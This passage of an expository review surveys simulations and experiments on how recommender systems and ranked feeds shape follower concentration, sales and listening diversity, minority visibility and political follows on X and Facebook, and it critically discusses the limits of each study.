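Suggestions can also affect links that no recommender proposed. Suppose Ali and Bea become friends through a suggestion. If Femi later befriends Bea, Femi may meet Ali through her, which would not have happened without the suggestion. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, such indirect links continued to form at a steady rate after the suggestions had ended. Counting only accepted suggestions leaves out these links.

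When suggestions begin may matter too. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, simulated networks of 100 users for 50 steps and switched on a content recommender at step 10, 25 or 40. Users could then follow the people who had posted the recommended content. Transitivity, which measures how often two contacts of the same person are also connected, was 0.27 with the early start and 0.24 with the late one. Content was also 9% more varied with the late start, while engagement differed by less than 8%.

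Koley and Digrajkar attribute the difference to timing: users who get recommendations late have time to form links between communities first, and these links survive once recommendations begin. But every run ended at step 50, so the late group had only 10 steps of recommendations and the early group had 40. They estimate that this shorter exposure explains just 15% of the difference. Running both groups for the same number of steps after the switch would test this more directly. The difference in transitivity also shrank from 10% with 100 users to 6% with 5,000, and was not statistically significant with 10,000. Koley and Digrajkar do not report how concentrated followers became, so their results are of little use in judging whether a late start would help smaller accounts.

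### When minorities become less visible

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) compared five recommendation algorithms on simulated networks of 1,000 accounts, usually with 30% in a minority group. It ranked accounts by PageRank, a score that counts an account's followers and gives more weight to those with high scores. A group's visibility was its share of the 100 highest-ranked accounts, the top 10%.

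In each of 30 rounds, every account followed its top suggestion and dropped one of its existing follows at random. Four of the algorithms increased the Gini coefficient of follower counts. They included a friend-of-friend algorithm that always chose the candidate with the most paths, and a version of Twitter's "Who to Follow".

The exception was Node2Vec, which describes each account's position in the network with a list of numbers and suggests the account with the most similar list. It reduced the Gini coefficient, probably because two accounts can have similar positions without either being popular. A recommender can therefore use the structure of the network without favouring the largest accounts. But every simulated user accepted the suggestions, so Ferrara and colleagues did not test whether users would like them.

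The effect on the minority depended mainly on homophily, the tendency to connect with people from one's own group. The results for the friend-of-friend algorithm, "Who to Follow" and a related algorithm based on longer random walks were similar:

| Whom people followed at the start | Effect on the minority's visibility |
|---|---|
| Both groups mostly followed the other group | Fell |
| Both groups favoured their own members equally strongly | Fell |
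| One group favoured its own members and the other favoured outsiders | Little change |
| Both favoured their own members, the minority more strongly | Could rise |

When a majority and a minority favour their own members equally, the majority's accounts start with more potential followers, and friend suggestion algorithms strengthen links towards them. A minority that favours its own members more strongly than the majority does can reverse this effect, because more of the paths through the network then lead to minority accounts.

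The losses in the first row may partly reflect the minority's visibility moving closer to its share of the population, because the minority starts with more than its proportional share of the top places when the majority mostly follows minority accounts. To tell whether a group has become underrepresented, researchers need its final visibility as well as the change.

The simulated suggestions also changed the network much more than Twitter's did. Each account followed about 30 others on average and accepted 30 suggestions, so the experiment replaced a large part of the network. Twitter's recommender increased the rate of new links by 22% and left the old ones in place. Ferrara and colleagues' results are better for predicting which groups might lose visibility than how much they would lose. A platform that expects a minority to lose visibility could choose a policy that favours links between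 groups.

### How much success depends on luck

Early luck can determine who becomes popular, even if nobody belongs to a disadvantaged group. Ionescu, Hannák and Pagan (2023), in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, modelled a platform where all users agree on which creators are best. Nobody has followers at the start. In each round, the platform suggests one creator to each user, who follows that creator only if the creator is better than everyone the user already follows.

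The probability of suggesting a creator is proportional to

(1 + number of followers)^α

α controls how strongly suggestions favour popular creators. With α = 0, every creator is equally likely to be suggested. With α = 1, a creator with 99 followers is ten times as likely to be suggested as one with nine. This is close to the two-step walk in a random network, where exposure is proportional to follower count. Negative values favour creators with few followers. When α is infinite, the recommender suggests only the creator who currently has the most followers.

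In that extreme case, Ionescu and colleagues proved that with very many users, the best of n creators has only a 1/n chance of ending up with the most followers, or 1% with 100 creators. The first suggestions are random, so one creator takes the lead by chance. The recommender then suggests that creator to everyone, and users follow that creator unless they already follow someone better. On average, the network stops changing after about two rounds.

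Better creators still have more followers when averaged over many repetitions. A platform could therefore be fair on average while almost every outcome is unfair to somebody. For any finite α, by contrast, every user eventually finds the best creator, though this can take a very long time.

Ionescu and colleagues also simulated 100 creators and 10,000 users for 1,000 rounds. They called the result fair to a creator who ranked at least as high by followers as by quality. With α = 1, many creators had only about a 50% chance of a fair result. Reducing the preference for popular creators, or slightly favouring unpopular ones, improved the chances of most of the better creators and slightly reduced those of the worst. Taking this too far also harmed the best creators, whom users took longer to find because they spent so many rounds on poor suggestions.

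However, users found good creators fastest when α was about 1. In this model, people follow a creator only if they prefer that creator to those they already follow, so a large following is useful evidence of quality. A platform that wants to please its users would therefore have little reason to choose the setting that is fairest to creators.

The advantage of popularity also depends on who is already popular. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) proves, for the same type of model with α = 1, that once follower counts are in order of quality, better creators can expect to gain more followers in the next round. Suggestions based on popularity can therefore help maintain a ranking that reflects quality, as well as one that began with luck.

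The model's percentages are not forecasts for any platform, because real users disagree about quality and get friend suggestions that depend on whom they follow. Its result about luck still limits what anyone can predict from follower counts. Someone who knows the recommender's rule may be able to predict that large accounts will gain the most, but will have little idea which of several similar newcomers will become large.

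## Tracking product and music recommendations over repeated use

The question of whether recommendations favour what is already popular arose for shops and streaming services before it arose for social platforms. In *The Long Tail* (2006), Chris Anderson argued that the internet would shift sales from hits to the "long tail", the many obscure products that each sell only a few copies. An online shop can offer far more products than a physical one, but its customers still have to find them. Anderson expected recommendations to solve this by leading people from familiar hits to niche products they hadn't heard of.

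Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that some common recommenders could reduce the diversity of products sold. These recommenders use collaborative filtering, the method behind suggestions such as "customers who bought this also bought".

### How collaborative filtering works

A content-based recommender uses the properties of products, such as a song's genre or mood, to find others similar to those a person already likes. Collaborative filtering uses what other people bought, played or rated instead of these properties. The basic version finds the customers whose purchases are most similar to the user's, then suggests the item most popular among them.

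Suppose a music shop has five customers:

| Customer | Albums bought |
|---|---|
| Lena | Folk, jazz |
| Omar | Folk, jazz, chart hit |
| Priya | Folk, jazz, chart hit |
| Sam | Folk, jazz, harp |
| Tom | Chart hit, rock |

Omar, Priya and Sam each have two albums in common with Lena, and Tom has none. Among the three similar customers, two bought the chart hit and one bought the harp album. If the shop leaves out albums Lena already owns, it suggests the chart hit.

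Some shops reduce this preference for hits by scoring each item on the share of its sales that went to similar customers. The chart hit then scores 2/3, because two of its three buyers are similar to Lena. The harp album's only buyer is similar to her, so it scores 1/1 and the shop suggests it instead.

Neither version of the recommender can suggest an album that nobody has bought. Lena might love a new lute album, but there are no sales to connect it to her. Fleder and Hosanagar thought this lack of sales data would hold back unpopular products, while each recommended sale would make popular ones more likely to be recommended again.

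### How a small lead can last

To study this feedback loop, Fleder and Hosanagar modelled a shop with only two products, White and Black. Without recommendations, each customer buys White with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and customers accept the suggestion with probability r, the adoption rate. White's chance of making the next sale is therefore

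p(1 − r) + r when White is ahead

p(1 − r) when White is behind

Suppose p = 0.7 and r = 0.5. A customer then buys White with probability 0.85 when it is ahead and 0.35 when it is behind. White's market share settles at 85% if it keeps an early lead. If Black gets ahead and stays there, White's share settles at 35%, even though customers choosing for themselves would buy White 70% of the time. White wins in about 73% of cases.

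| White's share without recommendations | Adoption rate | White's possible long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 93% |
| 70% | 50% | 85% or 35% |
| 60% | 25% | 70% or 45% |
| 55% | 75% | 89% or 14% |

In the first row, White always wins. Even when it is behind, it gets more than two-thirds of new sales, so it soon catches up. In the last row, customers have only a slight preference and usually accept suggestions, so early luck can give either product most of the market.

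The third row shows how a recommender can make sales more equal. If Black wins, the shares are 45% and 55%, more even than the original 60% and 40%. However, Fleder and Hosanagar found that average concentration increased for most combinations of p and r. With two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance between White's share and one half. In the second row, the coefficient rises from 0.20 to an average of about 0.30.

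### From simulated shops to real ones

The two-product model does not include personal taste, so Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers and 50 products. They placed both on a map, where customers preferred the products closest to them. Each customer knew only some of the products, mostly mainstream ones. A recommendation made the customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it.

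| Recommender | Gini for sales | Different products bought per customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Basic collaborative filtering | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Collaborative filtering that discounts popular items | 0.74 | 1.83 |

Basic collaborative filtering reduced both individual and collective diversity. The version that discounts popular items led each customer to buy a wider range of products but made total sales more concentrated, a result researchers now call the diversity paradox. Customers discovered products that were new to them, but these were often the same ones other people had already found.

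Most of the increase in concentration came from persuasion, where a recommendation makes customers more likely to buy a product they already know. When recommendations only told customers about products, basic collaborative filtering raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the version with the discount lowered it by 1.4%. With little or no persuasion, the shop sold more and customers found products closer to their tastes. With strong persuasion, sales rose further but customers bought products that suited them less well.

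The effect of collaborative filtering also depends on what the shop used before. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than with either type of collaborative filtering. Switching to collaborative filtering could therefore help little-known products in a shop that previously showed a best-seller list, as Anderson expected, but harm them in a shop that previously made no suggestions.

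*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) later tested the prediction in a randomised trial with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products at a major North American retailer. Collaborative filtering reduced the diversity of sales across a wide range of product categories compared with no recommendations. The reduction was larger when recommendations were based on purchases rather than product views. Diversity could rise for individual customers even as it fell across all customers, because similar customers explored the same kinds of products.

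Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but the market share of these products fell because popular products gained even more. Similarly, when Twitter introduced "Who to Follow", smaller accounts gained followers, but popular accounts gained more. Anderson's prediction holds for the number of copies niche products sell, and Fleder and Hosanagar's holds for their market share. A small producer may care more about copies sold, since they determine its income.

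### Why music collections became more alike

Some critics of personalisation, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, feared that recommendations would keep people within their existing interests and leave them with less in common. Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, using data from an add-on to iTunes, Apple's music player. The add-on suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing.

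On installation, the add-on also collected the history of each user's music library, so Hosanagar and colleagues could see which songs people had added before they received any suggestions. They compared 858 people who installed the add-on in March 2007 with 858 who installed it from May onwards. The later group had not yet received suggestions, so it served as a control group. For both groups, "before" means January and February, and "after" means March and April.

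| Measure | Add-on users, before | Add-on users, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs added | 97,226 | 173,088 | 106,431 | 97,553 |
| Different artists | 9,709 | 13,741 | 9,928 | 9,281 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.906 | 0.877 | 0.905 | 0.908 |
| Pairs of people with an artist in common | 24% | 46% | 20% | 20% |

Contrary to Sunstein's fear, the add-on users became more alike, partly because they added 78% more songs. This gave any two people more chances to have an artist in common, which Hosanagar and colleagues call the volume effect. They call the rest the product-mix effect, meaning that people's choices would have overlapped more even if they had added no more songs than before.

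To separate the volume effect from the product-mix effect, the researchers drew random samples from the later songs so that both periods had the same number of songs. The share of pairs with an artist in common then rose by 10 percentage points relative to the control group, instead of 23. The product-mix effect therefore accounts for about 44% of the increase and the volume effect for about 56%.

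The study measured only what people added to their libraries, so the product-mix effect may not reflect a change in taste. People's tastes could have stayed the same while they discovered more artists who suited them. The effect also occurred mainly between people who had started with different music, while those with similar music became more alike only because they added more songs.

Similarity increased while concentration fell, which can happen when people spread their songs over more artists.

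The study does not contradict Fleder and Hosanagar's prediction about collaborative filtering, because the add-on relied about 90% on the content of the music. A content-based recommender can suggest an obscure artist who sounds like a famous one, even if few people have bought the obscure artist's songs.

The study also lacked random assignment. Hosanagar and colleagues matched the two groups on library size, past downloads and other characteristics, but people chose when to install the add-on. Someone who had just become more interested in music might have installed it and added more songs for the same reason. This could exaggerate the volume effect in particular.

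### Following the feedback loop for longer

The music study compared two two-month periods, which were too short to show what happens when a recommender repeatedly retrains on choices it has influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated this feedback loop and concluded that it made users more alike and recommendations less useful. Barlacchi and colleagues group this study with other simulations in which small initial biases grow into large imbalances as users and algorithms adapt to each other.

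Barlacchi and colleagues cite two 2020 studies of the streaming service Spotify, one by Ashton Anderson and colleagues and a field experiment by Holtz and colleagues, as evidence that recommendations reduce the diversity of listening over time. These findings seem to conflict with the result from the simulated shop, where customers bought a wider range of products.

Later simulations tried to resolve such conflicts by making the feedback loop more realistic. Many earlier simulations had used ratings instead of purchases or plays, trained the recommender only once, or compared only a few algorithms. In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the regular retraining of several recommenders, using data from Amazon. They concluded that the feedback loop increased individual diversity while reducing collective diversity. Individual diversity rose mostly among moderate and heavy buyers and changed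 little among light buyers.

Their 2026 simulation added music and tracked diversity from month to month. It largely confirmed the earlier result for collective diversity on Amazon but changed the conclusion about individuals.

### Simulating two years of choices

The 2026 simulation used purchase histories from Amazon, with 1,021 people and 1,448 items, and listening histories from the music service Last.fm, with 366 people and 9,254 artists. The Amazon items appear to be product categories, such as coffee, so buying a new brand of coffee would count as a repeat. On Last.fm, a new song by a familiar artist also counts as a repeat. Individual diversity therefore refers to the range of categories or artists, and would not reflect exploration within them.

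The simulation worked as follows:

1. Barlacchi and colleagues trained and tested each recommender on the first six months of real data.
2. On each simulated day, every person made as many choices as they had made on that day in the real data.
3. For each choice, the adoption rate gave the probability that the person picked from the recommender's top 20 items. Items with higher scores were more likely to be picked. Otherwise, the person made an unaided choice.
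4. At the end of each month, the recommender was ready for retraining, and Barlacchi and colleagues updated it with the simulated choices. They also updated the model of unaided choice.
5. The cycle continued for 24 months. In the second year, the training data included only the latest 12 months and the original real data.

The simulation covered adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, with each version repeated five times. Recommendations had no effect at 0%, while at 100% people chose only from the recommender's lists.

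For unaided choices, each person considered a shortlist made up of the most popular items overall (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and random unfamiliar items (20%). A formula then gave each item a probability of being chosen, based partly on its popularity and partly on chance. People who had tried new items more often in the real data also made more exploratory choices in the simulation.

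Barlacchi and colleagues compared eight recommenders. Six used collaborative filtering: ItemKNN, BPR, NeuMF, NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL. ItemKNN is the simplest and suggests items that often appear in other people's histories alongside items the person has already chosen. SpectralCF looks for patterns in the whole network that links people to items. The other two, DeepFM and DCN-V2, also used information about the people and items, such as age and product category.

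### How the algorithm and the market affect concentration

Concentration and similarity changed much more on Amazon, while individual diversity changed much more on Last.fm:

| Effect of a higher adoption rate after two years | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of all choices | Generally rose, sharply with some recommenders | Changed little, and was often highest at middle rates |
| Similarity between people | More than doubled with three recommenders | Rose by at most about 15% |
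| Individual diversity | Changed slightly, usually rising at high rates | Rose sharply with every recommender |

SpectralCF caused the largest increase in concentration on Amazon. The Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody used recommendations and 0.95 when everyone relied on them. As adoption rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, increased by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. ItemKNN also increased sales of the top items but directed more purchases towards niche and moderately popular ones.

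In the accuracy tests before the simulation, SpectralCF's suggestions covered only 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25 of the 1,448. DCN-V2 covered 4.1% and BPR covered 7.5%, while the other five recommenders covered between 39% and 71%. The three with the lowest coverage later caused the sharpest increases in concentration and similarity. A shop could check coverage before launching a recommender, although three cases on one dataset don't establish a general rule.

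A recommender could be accurate and still cover most of the catalogue. SGL covered 71% of the Amazon items and was the most accurate recommender on two of the three measures. But ItemKNN was among the least accurate on Amazon, so a shop that chose it to help niche products might make worse suggestions.

On Last.fm, the most popular artists gained almost no new listeners. Their plays increased mainly because existing listeners returned to them more often. Plays can therefore become more concentrated without people becoming much more alike. ItemKNN was again an exception, because it brought new listeners to niche artists and slightly reduced similarity.

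With SpectralCF, individual diversity on Last.fm rose mostly because people spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, rather than because they explored new ones. For example, if a listener plays one artist nine times and another once, then switches to five plays each, their individual Gini falls from 0.40 to 0 even though they have not discovered any new artists.

Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that similarity changed less on Last.fm than on Amazon because people's choices were spread over a much larger catalogue. Last.fm had about 25 artists per listener, compared with 1.4 items per customer on Amazon. This is plausible, but shopping also differs from listening in other ways, so varying the catalogue size within one dataset would be a better test.

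### Why the diversity paradox changes over time

At the end of the two years, people in simulations with higher adoption rates generally had more varied habits, particularly on Last.fm. This is the individual half of the diversity paradox. But at every adoption rate, individual diversity fell month after month.

A higher adoption rate mainly made people's habits more varied at the start. Those habits then narrowed in much the same way as everyone else's. Variety fell almost steadily on Amazon, while on Last.fm it fell quickly at first and then more slowly.

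Some earlier studies may have seemed to disagree because some compared groups while others followed people over time. This does not explain every disagreement, because the studies also used different algorithms, products and measures.

Collective concentration also increased over time in both datasets, but more and more slowly. The simulated markets seemed to be approaching a limit short of everyone buying the same product.

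### How much depends on the model of unaided choice

The simulated people had a strong tendency towards repetition even without a recommender, since past favourites made up 40% of their shortlists. The formula for choosing from the shortlist could strengthen this tendency. If we leave out its random term, its small bonus for rare items and the differences in how exploratory people are, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

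(1 + s)^G

where s is the item's total number of purchases or plays and G is the person's individual Gini. Consider one item with 999 purchases and another with nine. For a person with a G of 0.2, the popular item is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen. For a person with a G of 0.6, it is about 16 times as likely. As people's habits become less even, they are drawn more strongly to popular items, which can make their habits less even still. This feedback loop operates without any recommendations.

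However, the model of unaided choice cannot be the only cause of the decline in individual diversity, because individual diversity also falls at an adoption rate of 100%, when nobody makes unaided choices. It falls at 0% too, when nobody uses the recommender, so neither the recommender nor the model of unaided choice is necessary for the decline.

One possible reason is that the individual Gini appears to use each person's whole history. As that history grows, the Gini can rise, meaning that measured diversity falls, even if the person's habits never change. Suppose a listener always gives half of their plays to one favourite artist and the other half to new artists, playing each new artist once. After four plays, the counts are 2, 1 and 1, and the Gini is 0.17. After 20 plays, the favourite has ten plays and ten other artists have one each, so the Gini is 0.41.

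We can't tell how much of the simulated decline comes from this effect. Calculating the Gini for each person's latest 100 choices would remove most of the effect, because every history would then have the same length. It would also help to calculate the same measure for the real Amazon and Last.fm users over the same two years. If their individual Gini rose just as quickly, we could learn little about the feedback loop from the simulated decline.

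The model of unaided choice matters more for comparisons between adoption rates, because it determines every choice at 0% adoption. In an invented example, the individual Gini ends at 0.50 with full adoption and 0.60 without recommendations, so the recommender seems to make habits more varied. If people explored more when choosing for themselves, the figure without recommendations might be 0.45, and the same recommender would seem to make habits narrower.

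Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the choice model can greatly change predictions about diversity, but they report no simulations with a different mix of popular, familiar and unfamiliar items. Their finding that recommendations make individuals' habits more varied is therefore uncertain. The increase in collective concentration on Amazon depends on the same baseline, but Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, which had real customers in its control group, supports the direction of that change.

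The differences between recommenders at full adoption are more reliable, because they do not depend on the model of unaided choice. On Amazon, SpectralCF and ItemKNN served the same people, who made the same number of choices on the same days, but SpectralCF concentrated purchases on a few top items, while ItemKNN led to more purchases of niche ones. A shop choosing between the two could use this result even if it knew little about how its customers would choose without recommendations.

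## Tracing how ranked feeds spread attention and change whom people follow

In the product simulations, people chose from a fixed catalogue. On a social platform, a recommended post can also lead a user to follow its author and then see more of that author's posts.

A ranked feed divides current views among posts and also leads users to follow accounts whose posts then appear in their later feeds. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, using simulations for views and an experiment on X for follows.

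### How seven ranking rules divide views

Morini and colleagues isolated the effect on views by keeping every follower link fixed. They ran 1,000 simulated users, or agents, for 60 days in YSocial, a simulator of platforms such as X and Bluesky. Each simulated hour, some agents became active. An active agent wrote a post 30% of the time, commented on one 50% of the time, and reacted to or shared one 20% of the time. To choose a post for a comment or reaction, the agent opened a feed of ten posts and picked one at random. Posts dropped out of all feeds after 72 hours.

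The simulation compared seven ways of filling the feed on two types of network. In the scale-free network, each new agent connected to ten existing agents and tended to choose those who already had many connections, which produced a few highly connected hubs. In the random network, chance alone determined the connections, so most agents had close to 20. The table gives the results for the scale-free network, averaged over ten runs.

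| Feed | How it fills the ten places | Gini for posts | Gini for creators | Posts that appeared at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | Newest posts on the platform | 0.68 | 0.26 | 38% |
| Popular | Posts with the most reactions | 0.99 | 0.73 | 2% |
| Similar users | Posts liked by users with similar likes | 0.19 | 0.24 | 99.7% |
| Similar posts | Posts whose likers also liked the user's favourites | 0.19 | 0.24 | 99.7% |
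| Followed, newest | Six places for followed accounts and four for the whole platform, newest first | 0.57 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Followed, popular | The same split, most reactions first | 0.84 | 0.72 | 74% |
| Several signals | A weighted score that includes recency, follows and past interactions | 0.46 | 0.42 | 98% |

Popularity ranking concentrated views. At any moment, every agent saw the same ten posts with the most reactions and could react only to those, so their lead grew. Other posts had to wait for one of the ten to expire. Ties went to the newest post, so a vacant place would usually go to whichever post was newest at the time. About half of all creators never appeared in anyone's feed.

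Agents picked posts at random, so the leading posts were no better than the rest. Even so, the number of reactions a post had after ten hours almost perfectly predicted how often it would appear later, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Small differences in the first few hours determined how often a post appeared over the rest of its three days. Luck therefore decided which posts gained views, much as Ionescu and colleagues found it could decide which creators gain followers.

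The newest-first feed also spread views unevenly across posts, probably because a post published at a busy hour soon sank below newer ones. But each creator published many posts over the 60 days, so good and bad timing largely averaged out, and the Gini coefficient for views across creators was only 0.26.

The two feeds based on similar users and similar posts, both forms of collaborative filtering, spread views widely because they showed different posts to different agents. Agents liked posts at random, so each had a different set of similar users, and no post could top every feed at once. Early reactions were almost unrelated to later views.

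Collaborative filtering often works differently in practice than in the simulation. In Lee and Hosanagar's trial, it made a retailer's sales less diverse, and Morini and colleagues warn that their own result does not show that working systems are free of popularity bias. The simulation's likes were random, but real people agree about many posts, so their likes concentrate on the same ones, and a recommender trained on those likes reproduces the pattern.

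A rule that recommends only posts other people have liked cannot show a post that nobody has liked yet. Since 99.7% of posts appeared, the simulation must have given new posts their first views in some other way, which probably contributed to the high coverage.

### Why well-connected creators gained most

Reserving six places in each feed for followed accounts gave each agent a different pool of posts. As a result, far more posts appeared in at least one feed than when everyone saw the newest posts on the platform. However, ranking those pools by popularity shifted views to creators who already had many connections.

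Suppose Rita has 200 followers and Otto has 10. Each publishes a post, all their followers see it, and one viewer in ten reacts. Rita's post gets 20 reactions and Otto's gets one. Anyone who follows both sees Rita's post first, and her post is far more likely to get one of the four places open to posts from the whole platform. In a newest-first feed, Rita would still get more views because she has more followers, but the reactions to her post would not push Otto's down.

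In the simulation, ranking the feed by popularity instead of newest first made almost no difference to the views of creators with fewer than 30 connections. Gains rose steeply above about 50 connections. The best-connected creators appeared in feeds about 10,000 more times over the 60 days but reached only about 75 more people, so most of their gain probably came from appearing more often to people who already saw their posts.

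The Gini coefficient for creators was almost the same whether popularity ranking covered the whole platform (0.73) or favoured followed accounts (0.72), but different creators benefited. With platform-wide ranking, creators succeeded by luck, regardless of how many connections they had. When the feed favoured followed accounts, the winners were mostly hubs, which already had many connections. A platform that tracked only the Gini coefficient could miss this difference.

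In the random network, which has no large hubs, the Gini coefficient for creators was still 0.73 with platform-wide popularity ranking but only 0.43 when the feed favoured followed accounts. Existing inequality in the network therefore caused much of the concentration in the feed that favoured followed accounts.

The feed that combined several signals also favoured hubs, but much less. The best-connected creators gained fewer than 2,000 extra appearances, compared with about 10,000 under popularity ranking. The combined feed gave the most weight to recency (0.28) and to whether the viewer followed the creator (0.25). It gave no weight to the total number of reactions in the final score, although popular posts made up one of the three groups of candidates.

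### What fixed links and random choices leave out

In the simulation, a creator whose post becomes popular gains views for at most three days. On a real platform, some viewers would follow the creator and see later posts too. Because the simulation keeps the links fixed, it probably understates the long-term advantage that popularity ranking gives to early winners.

The simulation may also understate concentration because its agents were as likely to choose the tenth post in the feed as the first, whereas real users pay more attention to posts near the top. Other simplifications could have the opposite effect. Real users have different interests, which may stop one post from becoming the most popular everywhere, and some posts deserve their popularity because they are better.

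The Gini values are therefore not forecasts for any platform. The difference between popularity ranking and newest-first ranking is more reliable, since it appeared in both networks and has a simple explanation. The finding that collaborative filtering was the most equal method is less reliable because it depends heavily on random likes.

### What happened when people switched feeds on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real users in the United States that tested whether feeds change whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The algorithmic "For you" feed reordered those posts, left some out and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

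The researchers paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Of these, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 had used the algorithmic one. Some people in each group were assigned to the other feed, so the study measured the effects of switching in both directions.

Gauthier and colleagues could examine the followed accounts of only the 2,387 participants who agreed to share their account names. Only 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. The researchers collected each participant's list of followed accounts once, after the seven weeks, and compared people who had switched feeds with people who had not.

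| Starting feed and type of account followed | Stayed on the same feed | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological: conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Chronological: political activists | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Algorithmic: conservative accounts | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Algorithmic: political activists | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). It also increased the following of political activists, entirely through conservative activists. That increase was less certain in these raw figures, but it was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Switching the algorithm on did not significantly change whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets, and switching it off had no significant effect on any type of account.

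For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, which gives some indication of what the new followers had seen. Activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% of those in the chronological feed. News organisations wrote 11% and 27%, respectively.

Exposure alone cannot explain the new follows, so users' responses must also have mattered. The algorithm showed more posts by both liberal and conservative activists, but only conservative activists gained followers. To predict how its feed will change the network, a platform therefore needs to know which posts lead to follows as well as which posts people see.

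The new follows then changed what people would see without the algorithm. Chronological feeds contained only posts from followed accounts, so any difference between groups had to come from whom people followed or how often those accounts posted. The share of posts by conservative accounts in these feeds was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

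This is the most direct evidence that a feed can influence later feeds by changing whom people follow, but it comes from a small group. The extension recorded posts for 599 people at the end of the study. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the estimate depends on only about 150 people. The confidence interval is therefore wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

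### Why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect

A follow lasts until the user removes it, so switching on an algorithmic feed can change whom someone follows, and switching it off doesn't reverse the change. Suppose Hana, who has always used the chronological feed, switches the algorithm on, discovers ten new accounts and follows them. Idris has used the algorithmic feed for years and already follows ten accounts he discovered there. When he switches the algorithm off, he stops receiving posts from accounts he doesn't follow, but he still sees posts from those ten.

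Gauthier and colleagues also offer this as an explanation for their political results. Switching the algorithm on shifted an overall index of participants' political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on which party they supported or on hostility between the parties. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had not expected such a one-sided result.

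The persistence of old follows does not fully explain why switching off the algorithmic feed had no effect. People who stayed on the feed could keep discovering new accounts through it, while people who left could not, so a gap should gradually have opened. Long-term users may already have found most of the accounts they wanted, or seven weeks may have been too short for a measurable gap. Tracking the same people for a year would help distinguish these explanations.

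The experiment also did not switch anyone's algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers used the behaviour of people who had the algorithmic feed before the study to infer that new follows would last. Those people may differ from the users who had chosen the chronological feed, who were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. The effects of switching on and switching off still differed after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

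The table gives weak evidence of such differences. After only seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7%) than people who had used it all along (9.8%). If exposure to the algorithm were the only difference between the groups, the long-term users should be at least as likely to follow these accounts. However, fewer than 300 people in the group that switched the algorithm on had account data, so the gap could be due to chance.

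### Comparing X with Facebook and Instagram

An earlier experiment seemed to show that feed algorithms had little political effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election.

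With the new feed, people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

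This experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it is comparable to the part of the X study that did the same for people who already used the algorithmic feed. That part found no significant political effect either. The two studies' results on switching the algorithm off are therefore consistent, and the X study also tested switching it on. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), likewise regards the results as complementary.

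Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting follows may also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal company documents, made a similar objection when the study came out. She argued that thousands of users had joined very large groups before the experiment, and that these groups would continue to fill their feeds (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Switching to chronological order would not remove them from those groups.

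The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it directly on Facebook or Instagram. A test would need people who had never used the algorithmic feed, and such people were probably rare on both platforms by 2020. Facebook friendships often begin offline, so the feed may influence them less than it influences follows on X.

The lack of an effect may have other causes. Iyer notes that participants' friends still used the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm could still influence which posts those friends saw and shared. Meta had also introduced unusually strong measures against extreme posts before the election, according to Haugen. Participants who kept the algorithmic feed may therefore have seen milder content than usual, which would make the two groups more alike.

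The posts might change too if everyone switched. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiment could not detect whether ranking algorithms change what people write. Someone who writes angry posts because the algorithm promotes them has little reason to stop when a small share of readers moves to another feed. The experiment on X has the same limitation.

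### Whether feeds concentrate followers

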